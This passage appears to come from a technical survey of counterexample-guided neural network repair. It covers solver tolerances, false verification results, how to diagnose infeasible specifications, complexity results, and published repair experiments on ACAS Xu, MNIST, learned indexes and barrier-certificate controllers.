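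Using such a solver directly to find counterexamples can go wrong. The loop asks for an input with g(θ,x) < 0, and a solver with error δ′ may return one with g(θ,x) as high as δ′. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, prevent this by asking for a larger violation than they need. They choose three numbers with

0 < δ′ < ε < δ,

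where δ is the violation that the user tolerates, ε is the amount by which they strengthen the query, and δ′ is the solver's error. In the notation used here, the argument goes as follows.

1. The loop asks for an input with g(θ,x) ≤ −ε.
2. If the solver returns an input, the error can have relaxed this by at most δ′, so g(θ,x) ≤ −ε + δ′. Since δ′ < ε, this is negative, and the counterexample is genuine.
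3. If the solver reports that there is no such input, this is a proof. So g(θ,x) > −ε on all of X, and the accepted network violates the property by less than ε, which is within the tolerance δ.

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and δ′ = 0.001, every returned input has a violation of at least 0.004, and an accepted network has a worst violation below 0.005. If the worst violation is 0.0045, the solver may either return an input or accept the network, and both outcomes are safe.

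The removal step must also be accurate enough. If it counts a stored input as satisfied whenever g ≥ −ρ, then ρ must be less than ε − δ′ (0.004 here), or the same input can keep reappearing as a counterexample. Under this condition, the packing bound applies with ε − δ′ − ρ as the margin. Choosing δ′ only slightly below ε therefore keeps the counterexamples genuine but allows many more rounds.

As with any tolerance, applying the rule to the stricter property g − ε ≥ 0 removes the remaining violation. A returned input may then have g slightly above zero, but never above δ′. The removal step requires g ≥ ε at that input, so the weights still have to change.

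Kong and colleagues' algorithm keeps a box of possible weights instead of proposing one set at a time. It uses each counterexample to cut away parts of the box that can't contain a solution, and splits the box when cutting makes no progress. A spurious counterexample does more harm here than in an ordinary repair loop. It cuts nothing away, so the algorithm keeps splitting until the box is tiny, and may then report that box as a solution although it contains none, even within the tolerance δ. They prove that, with the rule in place, the algorithm always terminates with an answer that is correct in the relaxed sense.

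Their method also allows properties that can be satisfied in more than one way, such as φ2. At each counterexample, it cuts the box once for each alternative and keeps the smallest box that contains everything left. But it has to search the space of weights by splitting boxes, which is unlikely to work for thousands of weights. The ε–δ′ rule doesn't depend on this search, so any repair loop with a solver of this kind can use it.

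Their use of local optimization also carries over. After finding a counterexample, they move it to a nearby input with a larger violation, which rules out more weights. In their experiments, this took less time than another full search.

### False "holds" results

If the verifier wrongly reports "holds", the loop stops and returns a network that still violates the property, and the log looks the same as that of a successful run.

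Troxell and colleagues found a bug that could cause this in a popular verifier, which they don't name. It affected properties that can be violated in several ways. For example, if class 1 must have the highest score, a counterexample is an input where class 2, class 3 or any other class beats it. The verifier should report "holds" only after ruling out every possible violation, but one preprocessing step returned the result for the last one it had checked. If class 2 could beat class 1 on some input but the last class checked couldn't, the verifier could report "holds" despite the counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug.

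φ2 as written would probably not have triggered the bug, which required a property with several alternatives. φ2 is violated only when "clear of conflict" beats all four other scores at once, which is a single case. A verifier can therefore pass every test on one property and still be wrong on another.

The main set of problems from Troxell and colleagues couldn't have exposed this bug, because "holds" was the right answer to all of them. They found it with a separate set of networks, for which they had made the allowed input changes slightly too large for the property to hold. A useful test set for a repair loop needs both problems where the property holds and problems where it fails, though false "holds" results matter more than false counterexamples.

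The competition results also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for Agate (an early prototype), 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The counts include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many networks a tool wrongly accepted. α,β-CROWN's one error was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed around hidden counterexamples, where it solved 59 of 60 problems. NeuralSAT made eight errors on the same benchmark.

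Some false "holds" results may go unnoticed. The organizers usually don't know the right answers, so a "holds" stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported "holds" for all 200 problems, while the next-best tool did so for 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but the proposers had removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

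Before a repair loop accepts a network, it should run the network on all stored counterexamples and attack it with far more restarts than usual. Checking with a second verifier that shares no code with the first is even better, because it can catch bugs in the first verifier as well as rounding errors. The loop also produces problems for testing a verifier. Each rejected network has a confirmed counterexample, so the right answer is "violated". For φ2, the network with constant outputs and g = 1 everywhere is a test problem whose right answer is "holds".

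Checking g ≥ m′ instead of g ≥ 0 protects against rounding errors if m′ is larger than those errors can be, but it does not protect against bugs. The removal step's margin should then be larger than m′. In the long term, the competition's organizers want tools to accompany each "holds" with a proof that a much simpler program could check.

| Fault | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No new counterexample, unchanged weights, searches that run up to the time limit | Double the limit, run several verifiers, store the lowest input that an attack finds and demand a margin there |
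| Incomplete verifier | "Unknown" before the time limit, a negative bound, attacks that find nothing | Split further, use a complete verifier, add a margin, train for tighter bounds |
| Spurious counterexample | The same input returns, and running the network there gives g ≥ 0 | Check every counterexample, use the ε–δ′ rule with ρ < ε − δ′, add a margin |
| False "holds" | None, unless an attack or a second verifier finds a violation | Use an independent verifier, attack the final network, test verifiers on problems with known answers, check g ≥ m′ |

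## Telling an impossible specification from a failed search

When training runs for hours without fixing every counterexample on the list, either no allowed weights satisfy the whole list or the search has missed them. The log can look the same in both cases. A failed search needs restarts or a better optimizer, but if the specification is infeasible, no optimizer will succeed until someone changes the property, the architecture or the set of weights that the repair may adjust.

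### What makes a specification infeasible

Two properties can contradict each other. A robustness property requires one class throughout a small box around a labelled input, and if two inputs with different labels are close together, their boxes overlap. Take the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 with radius 0.3, which gives the boxes [0, 0.6] and [0.4, 1]. Every input from 0.4 to 0.6 then needs both classes. As Boetius and colleagues define robustness, a tie for the highest score passes, so a network can still satisfy both properties if the difference between the two scores is

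ReLU(0.4 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.6),

which is zero on the whole overlap. With any margin, the input 0.5 alone proves that no network will do. One remedy is a smaller radius. Another, which Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, describe from earlier work on robust training, replaces each box with the set of points that are closer to its labelled input than to any other.

The architecture can also be too small. Suppose a network with one input must output at least 1 on [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], and at most 0 on [0.45, 0.55]. An affine model wx + c can't do this, because its output at 0.5 is the average of its outputs at 0 and 1, which is at least 1. A single hidden ReLU unit doesn't help. The output a·ReLU(wx + b) + c only ever rises or only ever falls as x increases, so it can't go down and come back up. Two units are enough:

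net(x) = 3·ReLU(0.45 − x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.55)

is 0 on the middle interval and at least 1.05 on the outer two.

A large enough network can still fail if the repair may change too few of its weights. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, the output at x = 0.5 must move from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5 must move from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. Changing two first-layer weights by Δ₂ and Δ₃ gives the outputs

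−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃.

If only Δ₂ is free, the first condition requires a value between 0.6 and 1, while the second requires a negative value. If only Δ₃ is free, the first output doesn't change. With both free, Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 satisfy both conditions.

Cohen and Stricman measured this effect on a network with 22 weights and biases. They let one or two weights vary and used an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas, to search for values that satisfy the property on all inputs. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that changing those weights can't repair the network. When the network had to satisfy two robustness properties at once, 5 of the 22 weights could repair it alone and the other 17 provably could not. Of the 231 pairs, 119 worked. Only 95 pairs include any of those five weights, so at least 24 of the successful pairs combine two weights that each fail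 alone. Cohen and Stricman suggest speeding up the search by discarding combinations that include a weight that failed alone, but on this network that would have discarded at least those 24 repairs.

Many tools repair only the last layer, which *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) reports sometimes made the problem infeasible. Having more outputs enlarges the solution space. In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair the last layer of language models and attribute the large solution space to having one output per vocabulary entry. In an ACAS Xu network, each score has 51 adjustable numbers in the last layer. If the weights have no bounds, the last layer can produce any desired scores at up to 51 stored inputs whose hidden-layer outputs, with a 1 appended for the bias, are linearly independent.

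Finally, the property may conflict with an accuracy requirement. For the first of their two properties, Cohen and Stricman also required the repaired network to classify a minimum number of its 1,562 training points correctly. Nine weights could each repair the network alone when the minimum was one point, four could when it was 1,000, and none could when it was 1,500. But 18 pairs of weights could repair it even with the minimum at 1,500, so the property and the accuracy requirement conflicted only when the repair was limited to one weight.

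### A finite list is enough to prove infeasibility

In the example with the three intervals, the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 prove that neither an affine model nor a single hidden unit can satisfy the property. Such a finite proof always exists if the weights come from a closed, bounded set Θ and g is continuous. The limit theorem for exchange methods already implied this for a bounded input set, but there is a direct argument:

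1. Suppose no weights in Θ satisfy the property. Then every θ in Θ has an input x_θ with g(θ,x_θ) < 0.
2. Since g is continuous, the property also fails at x_θ for all weights in some small ball around θ.
3. These balls cover Θ. By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of them already cover a closed, bounded set.
4. Collect the inputs that belong to those finitely many balls. Any allowed weights lie in one of the balls and violate the property at its input, so no allowed weights satisfy this finite list.

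If the weights are unbounded, there may be no finite list of counterexamples that proves a specification impossible. Suppose the output θx must be at least √x for x from 0 to 1. Any input x > 0 requires θ ≥ 1/√x, so no θ works for every input, but a large enough θ works for any finite list of them. The most-violating counterexample for θ is x = 1/(4θ²), which requires the next weight to be at least 2θ. A loop that starts at θ = 1 and always takes the smallest allowed weight therefore doubles θ forever. If the repair limits θ to at most 100, the removal step reports infeasibility at the seventh counterexample, which requires θ ≥ 128.

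When the constraints are linear in the p free weights, a conflict among them can always be narrowed to at most p + 1 constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem, by which finitely many convex sets in p dimensions have a common point if every p + 1 of them do. An affine model with one input has two weights, so three constraints are enough, as in the example. For a last-layer repair of an ACAS Xu network with a linear property, 256 are enough.

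A linear-programming solver can supply the proof in a form that anyone can check. For the affine model, the three inputs require

c ≥ 1, w + c ≥ 1 and −w/2 − c ≥ 0.

Adding the first, the second and twice the third gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 2. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the infeasibility certificate, and checking them takes only arithmetic, which also protects against rounding errors in the solver. The same multipliers give a lower bound on the violation. If every requirement may be violated by s, the sum becomes 0 ≥ 2 − 4s, so s must be at least 1/2. The constant output 0.5 attains this bound. One hidden unit can't do better, because its output is monotonic and so is at least as high at 0.5 as the lower of its values at 0 and 1.

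### Which loops find the proof

If the input set is also closed and bounded, V is continuous and has a maximum on Θ. If the property is infeasible, this maximum is a negative number −η, so every allowed network violates the property by at least η at some input.

By the limit theorem, a loop that uses most-violating counterexamples and an exact removal step must then reach an unsatisfiable list of counterexamples. Even without a margin, the packing bound limits how many rounds this takes if η replaces the margin, because every most-violating counterexample has a violation of at least η. If each counterexample only reaches a fixed fraction α of the worst violation, the bound still holds with αη instead of η.

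Arbitrary counterexamples may never reveal the conflict. If θ in the creeping-weight example is limited to values between 0 and 0.9, the property becomes infeasible, and the input x = 1 is enough to prove it. But the early-exit verifier can still return the same counterexamples as before, in which case the loop never detects the infeasibility.

Gradient training can't normally prove that a specification is impossible, because it can get stuck even when a solution exists. In ordinary network training, a loss that stops falling is therefore only evidence about the optimizer. Convex repairs are a partial exception. If the constraints are linear in the weights and training minimises only the sum of the violations, then a point where the slope is exactly zero and the sum is still positive yields multipliers that prove no solution exists. Someone still has to extract and check those multipliers,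 and in practice training stops near such a point rather than exactly at it.

### Sorting the failures on a learned index

The experiment with database-index models by Boetius and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also shows how many repairs were impossible and how many each method missed. A learned index predicts a key's position in a sorted list. The researchers generated ten lists of 190,000 random integers. For each list, a small neural network sends a key to one of ten linear models, which predicts its position. The specification for each linear model has one property for each key it handles, about 19,000 in total. The model's prediction must be within 100 positions of the key's true position, or 150 in an easier version, for all integers between the key's two neighbours in the list.

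They compared three methods on the resulting 100 linear models:

- The quadratic program is infeasible exactly when no linear model meets the specification with a margin of 0.01 positions.
- SpecRepair could take at most two rounds of repair.
- Ouroboros, a tool by Tan, Zhu and Guo, adds the counterexamples to the training data and computes a new least-squares fit, for at most five rounds.

The quadratic program failed on 28 models at the stricter bound and 3 at the looser one, so these repairs are impossible. The other methods' failures can then be split into impossible specifications and failed searches. This split assumes that the small margin did not rule out any model that another method repaired. The successes in the table include models that needed no repair.

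| Error bound | Method | Success | Impossible | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quadratic program | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| 100 | SpecRepair | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| 100 | Ouroboros | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| 150 | Quadratic program | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 150 | SpecRepair | 94 | 3 | 3 |
| 150 | Ouroboros | 77 | 3 | 20 |

At the stricter bound, two thirds of SpecRepair's failures were impossible cases, compared with 40% of Ouroboros's. Without the exact solver, someone who saw SpecRepair's 42% failure rate might have spent weeks tuning its optimizer to repair at most 14 more models. The limits on rounds may also explain some of the missed repairs.

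A rough calculation suggests why the bound of 100 so often can't be met. In a block of 19,000 random keys, the middle key's deviation from a straight line between the ends has a standard deviation of about √19,000/2, or 69 positions. The deviation is usually larger somewhere else in the block. A better optimizer can't reduce these deviations, but splitting the list among more linear models would.

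Ouroboros misses repairs because least squares minimizes the average squared error, while the specification limits the largest error. Suppose a constant must be within 5 of the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The constant 5 works, but the least-squares fit is 2, which misses the last value by 8. Adding another copy of that value to the data moves the fit to 3.33, a second copy moves it to 4.29, and a third moves it to 5. A search limited to two rounds would have failed even though the problem is solvable.

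### How hard the exact answer is

For a whole network, deciding whether any weights satisfy a stored list is as hard as exact training, because an exact target such as "the output equals 3" can be written as two linear requirements, that the output is at least 3 and at most 3. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) study the problem of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can fit a finite set of data points exactly. The problem is NP-complete with one output. With two inputs and two outputs, it is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Many NP-complete problems have good general-purpose solvers, but Bertschinger and colleagues know of none for ∃ℝ-complete problems. The exact methods take at least exponential time in the number of variables.

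The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights, which happens even in networks without ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that verifying networks of purely linear units is ∃ℝ-complete when the weights may vary within small ranges, although it takes only polynomial time when the weights are fixed.

Some solvable lists of constraints have only irrational solutions, so a solver using ordinary computer numbers can't find exact weights for them. This can't happen if some weights satisfy every constraint with some margin, because nearby rational weights then work too. Bertschinger and colleagues leave open whether approximate training is in NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the exact problem may not be decidable for activation functions such as the sigmoid.

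Some hardness results for training do not apply to the list. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a proof that training is NP-hard even without hidden units, but that proof concerns fitting the data as well as possible, which corresponds to minimising J. Deciding whether a single ReLU can fit a list exactly is a linear programming problem, in which a positive target gives an equation and a target of zero requires the ReLU's input to be at most zero. *Why ReLU?* (2026) lists other polynomial-time cases, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs or a fixed width.

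Deciding feasibility for the full property is harder still. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that finding weights from an allowed set that make a ReLU classifier robust around a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while attacking a given classifier is NP-complete. Without the restriction on weights, the first problem would be trivial, because a classifier that always returns the same class is robust everywhere. Marro and Lombardi stress that the result is about the worst case.

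In practice, Cohen and Stricman's solver handles networks with up to a few hundred parameters and treats one or two of them as free variables. Its algorithm for nonlinear arithmetic takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables. On the network with 22 parameters, trying all single weights for the first property took 110 seconds, and trying all pairs took about two and a half hours.

### A procedure for diagnosis

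Since it is usually infeasible to determine exactly whether the whole network can satisfy the list of counterexamples, it makes sense to solve the problem exactly for a smaller set of free weights, such as the last layer. If changing the last layer alone can satisfy the list, then the whole network can too, and the training run failed to find a solution that exists. If it can't, a repair that changes other layers may still exist.

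1. Check the properties without the network. For each stored input, ask whether any scores satisfy all requirements there, with the margin. For linear properties this is a small linear program. Do the same wherever the input sets of two properties overlap, even if the verifier has found no counterexample there. A failure means that the properties contradict each other, and no architecture will help.

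2. Solve the stored list for the last layer, leaving out J, the margin and any accuracy demand. A linear property gives a linear program, while φ2 needs a mixed-integer solver. If there is a solution, use it as a starting point for training, then put the other demands back one at a time. The first one that makes the problem infeasible is part of the conflict. (If it is the margin, try a smaller one.)

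3. If there is no solution, find a minimal conflict. Remove one input at a time and leave it out if the rest is still infeasible. What remains is a list in which every input matters, usually short enough to read. Weight bounds can be part of the conflict too, so test whether it disappears without them.

4. Free more weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program can test each layer of a decoupled network separately. For very small networks, an SMT solver can test pairs of weights, including weights that failed individually.

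5. Widen the network if freeing weights isn't enough. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that one hidden layer with more units than data points can fit any data in which no input has two different targets. A wide enough layer can therefore satisfy any stored list that passed step 1, though not necessarily the property between the stored inputs. Fu and Li's patch networks are a more targeted way to add units, since each one corrects a whole linear region. Looking for the smallest sufficient network is rarely worthwhile: according to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), minimising the number of hidden units exactly is NP-hard even with one input. Doubling the width until the list becomes solvable is simpler.

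6. If the architecture has to stay as it is, compute the smallest s for which some allowed weights satisfy g ≥ −s at every stored input. No weights in that set can satisfy the property more closely than this on all of X. The people responsible for the specification can then decide whether a violation of that size is acceptable.

After any of these changes, the loop can continue with the old list of counterexamples, as long as the property still covers each stored input. If a removal step now succeeds but the verifier keeps returning "unknown", the problem may be the verifier instead.

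## What repair experiments report about rounds, time and failures

In published experiments, most repair runs end with a proof, and most of the others reach a time limit or fail in the removal step. The main evidence comes from Boetius and colleagues, who solved the same repair problems twice, once with an early-exit verifier and once with one that returns most-violating counterexamples.

### One tool, two exit rules

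Their 234 problems fall into four groups:

- ACAS Xu: 34 networks that violate φ2.
- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: 50 repairs of one small image classifier. Each repair must make it robust around a different group of 25 training images, with a radius of 0.03.
- Collision detection: 100 repairs of one network that predicts whether two particles will collide. Each covers a group of ten inputs with a radius of 0.05, and some of these inputs already satisfied the property.
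- Learned indexes: 50 first-stage networks, which send each key to one of 304 linear models and may miss the right one by at most one place.

Both verifiers are versions of ERAN, an existing tool that combines quick bounds with a mixed-integer solver. In early-exit mode, the solver stops at the first input where g is below a small negative threshold. In optimal mode, it continues until it finds the minimum of g. For ACAS Xu, the tool also splits the input box and searches the parts in parallel. The early-exit version ends all these searches once one of them finds a counterexample, while the optimal version completes them all. Using two versions of the same tool is a fair way to isolate the effect of the exit rule, because two unrelated tools would have differed in much more.

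The removal step was the penalty training from *SpecRepair*, and every search added one counterexample. The time limit was three hours for each ACAS Xu or MNIST repair and one hour for the others. This table gives the number of successful repairs, converted from percentages where necessary, with the number of weights calculated from the published architectures:

| Problems | Weights | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | Gradient attack first | SpecAttack first |
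|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (34) | 13,305 | 28 | 34 | not reported | 34 |
| MNIST (50) | 64,970 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learned indexes (50) | 321 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Collision detection (100) | 202 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

On ACAS Xu and MNIST, the optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit verifier usually took less time. On collision detection, the optimal verifier also tended to need fewer rounds, while on the learned indexes the number of rounds did not vary. The savings in rounds agree with the theory of exchange methods, which favours the worst counterexample. On the two groups of tiny networks, the total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

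The optimal verifier's six failures on ACAS Xu were all timeouts. The early-exit verifier repaired the same six networks, so their specifications were feasible. The choice of verifier hardly affected the quality of the repairs, with median accuracies differing by at most 0.4 percentage points in each group.

Boetius and colleagues report which verifier needed fewer rounds, but not how many rounds each needed. Their results therefore can't show how far the packing bound overestimates the number of rounds in a real repair.

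### Why the early-exit loops stopped

Proposition 4.5 shows that an early-exit loop may never stop. Yet 220 of the 234 early-exit runs ended with a proof, compared with 212 of the runs with the optimal verifier. Boetius and colleagues leave the explanation to future work and suggest that a finer classification of verifiers, or better conditions for termination, could help.

The training settings in the experiments may partly explain this, though that is a conjecture. The removal step used a "satisfaction constant" of 0.0001, so it required g ≥ 0.0001 at the stored counterexamples. Because of this margin, which the loop in Proposition 4.5 lacks, the packing bound applies if the weights stay bounded and every removal step succeeds. The creeping weight, for example, would pass 1 after at most 10,000 counterexamples.

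But such a small margin can't explain why the runs ended within hours. At one round per minute, even 10,000 rounds would take a week, and the packing bound for thousands of weights is far larger. Overshooting the margin probably matters more. On MNIST, the removal step trains for a tenth of an epoch, about 190 weight updates, before it checks whether the stored counterexamples are gone, so it can go well past the margin. The verifier may also return easier counterexamples than those in the proof. Logging g at each stored input after every removal step would show how much the training overshoots, and a run without the satisfaction constant would show whether the margin matters.

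The 220 successes are limited evidence about other networks. On ACAS Xu and MNIST, all 84 early-exit runs succeeded. If these were independent random draws from a larger set of repair problems, we could be 95% confident that the loop fails on at most 3.5% of that set. The runs are less informative than that, because all 34 ACAS Xu networks had to satisfy the same property and all 50 MNIST repairs started from the same classifier. The networks are also tiny by current standards.

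Some repair attempts failed even though a repair existed. On collision detection, 90 repairs succeeded with the early-exit verifier and 88 with SpecAttack, a falsifier described below, so at least two of the problems that failed with SpecAttack had a repair. Boetius and colleagues explain that training sometimes can't remove the counterexamples one search method finds but can remove those found by another. Restarting a stuck repair with a different search method is therefore worth trying before changing the specification.

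### Running a falsifier first

If a loop searches for counterexamples with a falsifier first, the verifier ideally runs only once, to prove the property. In the experiments of Boetius and colleagues, the verifier often found further counterexamples, so the loop needed several more rounds.

The experiments tested this with two falsifiers. One was the gradient attack mentioned earlier, which generally found nothing on ACAS Xu. On MNIST, its searches were about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier's, and it sometimes found larger violations, which could also reduce the number of rounds. Starting with this attack was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST repairs. Using only the early-exit verifier was fastest in 26%, and using only the optimal verifier was never fastest. Since the attack worked on MNIST but generally not on ACAS Xu, an operator should test a falsifier on the network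 being repaired before relying on it.

The other falsifier, SpecAttack, comes from *SpecRepair* and uses a global optimizer. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, it was not meaningfully faster than the verifier and tended to find smaller violations. On ACAS Xu, which has only five, it searched about ten times as fast as the verifier. Total repair time improved less. In some runs the loop needed more rounds, and in others the final verifier calls took longer than without SpecAttack, probably because different counterexamples lead training to different weights.

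One of these repairs counted as a success but changed the network's advice on most inputs. Boetius and colleagues measured accuracy on ACAS Xu as the share of inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. For the network N₂,₇, the repair with SpecAttack had an accuracy of only 14.5%, while the early-exit repair had 99.5%. Both repaired networks provably satisfy φ2, and the average change in their scores was almost the same, 0.16 and 0.17. The median accuracy over all SpecAttack repairs was still 99.6%, so this failure does not show up in the median.

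### SpecRepair's own results

The original loop in *SpecRepair* also searches for counterexamples with SpecAttack first and calls the verifier ERAN when SpecAttack finds no more. The paper reports that one verifier call is typically enough. The loop runs for at most a fixed number of repair steps, so it always stops, but the network may not be repaired by then.

SpecRepair's ACAS Xu experiment had 36 problems, each with a three-hour limit. SpecRepair repaired 28 and ran out of time on six, and the verifier returned "unknown" on the other two. The median time was 573 seconds, and the median accuracy was 99.5%. All 28 successes were among the 33 problems for φ2. The remaining three problems were φ7 on one network, φ8 on another and a combination of five properties, and SpecRepair repaired none of them. The experiment therefore shows good results for φ2 but gives little evidence about other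 properties.

The same experiment compared three other methods:

- nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It repaired 29 networks in a median time of ten seconds, but their median accuracy was only 87.6%.
- DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss. It repaired three.
- The method of Goldberger and colleagues timed out on every problem.

SpecRepair left five φ2 problems unrepaired, four because of timeouts and one because of an "unknown" result. In their later study, Boetius and colleagues repaired all five networks with the early-exit loop under the same three-hour limit. They attribute their higher success rate to better interaction between the loop and the verifier. The earlier timeouts therefore did not show that these repairs were impossible or that the loop would have run forever.

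The two studies' results on early exit seem to conflict. SpecRepair repaired more networks when its falsifier continued to the minimum than when it stopped at the first violation, but Boetius and colleagues repaired more when the verifier stopped early. This is likely because a falsifier can approach a minimum quickly, whereas a verifier has to prove that nothing lower exists. It therefore makes sense to let a falsifier keep searching for a larger violation but to let a verifier exit early.

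On image classifiers, SpecRepair's success depended on how much it had to repair at once. It made an MNIST classifier robust around single images in all 100 attempts, around groups of ten in all ten attempts, and around groups of 25 in three of four. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0% after single-image repairs and about 93% after group repairs. On CIFAR-10, SpecRepair succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, failed in five, timed out in six and ended with "unknown" in one. DL2 succeeded in all 100, but it took a median of 7.4 hours, compared with 71 minutes for SpecRepair, and its repaired networks were less accurate.

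### Adding obstacles to a certified controller

A more recent experiment tests repair under a specification that keeps growing. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a neural controller and a barrier certificate that proves it safe. The certificate is a function B of the system's state that is at most zero at every initial state and positive at every unsafe one. Under the controller, its value at the next step is at most λB, with λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below zero from any initial state, so the system never reaches an unsafe one. A new obstacle adds unsafe states that the old proof does not cover.

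Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control tasks. As a baseline, they retrained the controller and the certificate from scratch after each obstacle, with a limit of two hours. Retraining failed in 17 of the 20 cases. It succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the tasks, taking between 19 and 25 minutes. On the fourth task, a pendulum, it failed even for the first obstacle, although the original certificate had taken only 21 minutes.

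A timeout does not show whether training stalled, verification took too long, or the certificate network was too small for so many obstacles. Retraining can work on other tasks, as it did in the loops Kresse and colleagues built for cruise control.

Retraining did worse at higher learning rates. The main experiments used 10⁻⁵, and Lv and colleagues also tried 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, with 20 runs for each task and obstacle. At 10⁻⁵ retraining again found a solution in the same three cases, but at the two higher rates all 800 runs timed out. Large steps may keep undoing earlier progress, as in the small examples with fixed step sizes, but the experiment doesn't test this. A rate below 10⁻⁵ might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

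Their own method leaves the old controller and certificate in place except in a box around the new obstacle. It works in up to three stages:

1. Keep the controller and solve a linear program for the last layer of a local certificate. The program imposes the conditions at the points of a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. For the condition on states that enter the box, the margin is W·K·η. Here W limits the sum of the absolute last-layer weights, K bounds how fast the last layer's inputs change with the state, and η is the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point.
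2. If the linear program fails, adjust the controller by gradient steps and solve the program again after each adjustment.
3. If that runs out of time, retrain both the controller and the certificate, but only inside the box.

Stage 1 has no counterexample loop, so the question of its termination does not arise, but its grid has the exponential growth described earlier.

The method handled all 20 obstacles, taking 11 to 932 seconds for each, including a final check that the old and new certificates fit together. The linear program was enough for 15 of them; three needed stage 2 and two needed stage 3. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over retraining, but this is the mean of only three ratios (about 22, 26 and 3.5) because retraining failed in every other case.

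The starting certificate made a large difference. On the pendulum and on a task with a car in a valley, stages 1 and 2 timed out for every obstacle when they started from the original certificate. Stage 1 solved the second to fifth obstacles in 11 to 15 seconds when it started from a certificate already repaired for an earlier obstacle.

Lv and colleagues also varied the size of the box for the third obstacle. The default box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, and the experiment scaled this extension. B1 and B2 are two benchmark systems from a control course. The times exclude the final check:

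| Scale | B1 | B2 | Car in a valley | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.8 | failed | failed | 8 s | 11 s |
| 1.0 | 11 s | 9 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| 1.2 | 17 s | 13 s | 95 s (stage 2) | 160 s (stage 2) |
| 1.4 | 92 s (stage 2) | 95 s (stage 2) | stage 2 timed out, retraining took 403 s | stage 2 timed out, retraining took 863 s |

A small box probably leaves too little room to steer around the obstacle, while a large one adds grid points and conditions. Lv and colleagues describe the failures in small boxes as infeasibility, but only part of this is proven. If an exact solution of the linear program still leaves a violation, then no last layer works with that controller, grid, margin and weight limit. Stages 2 and 3 only ran out of time, so another controller or certificate might still work in the same box. Lv and colleagues advise starting with a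 small box and enlarging it after each failure, which an operator can do without knowing whether the smaller box had no repair or the search missed one.
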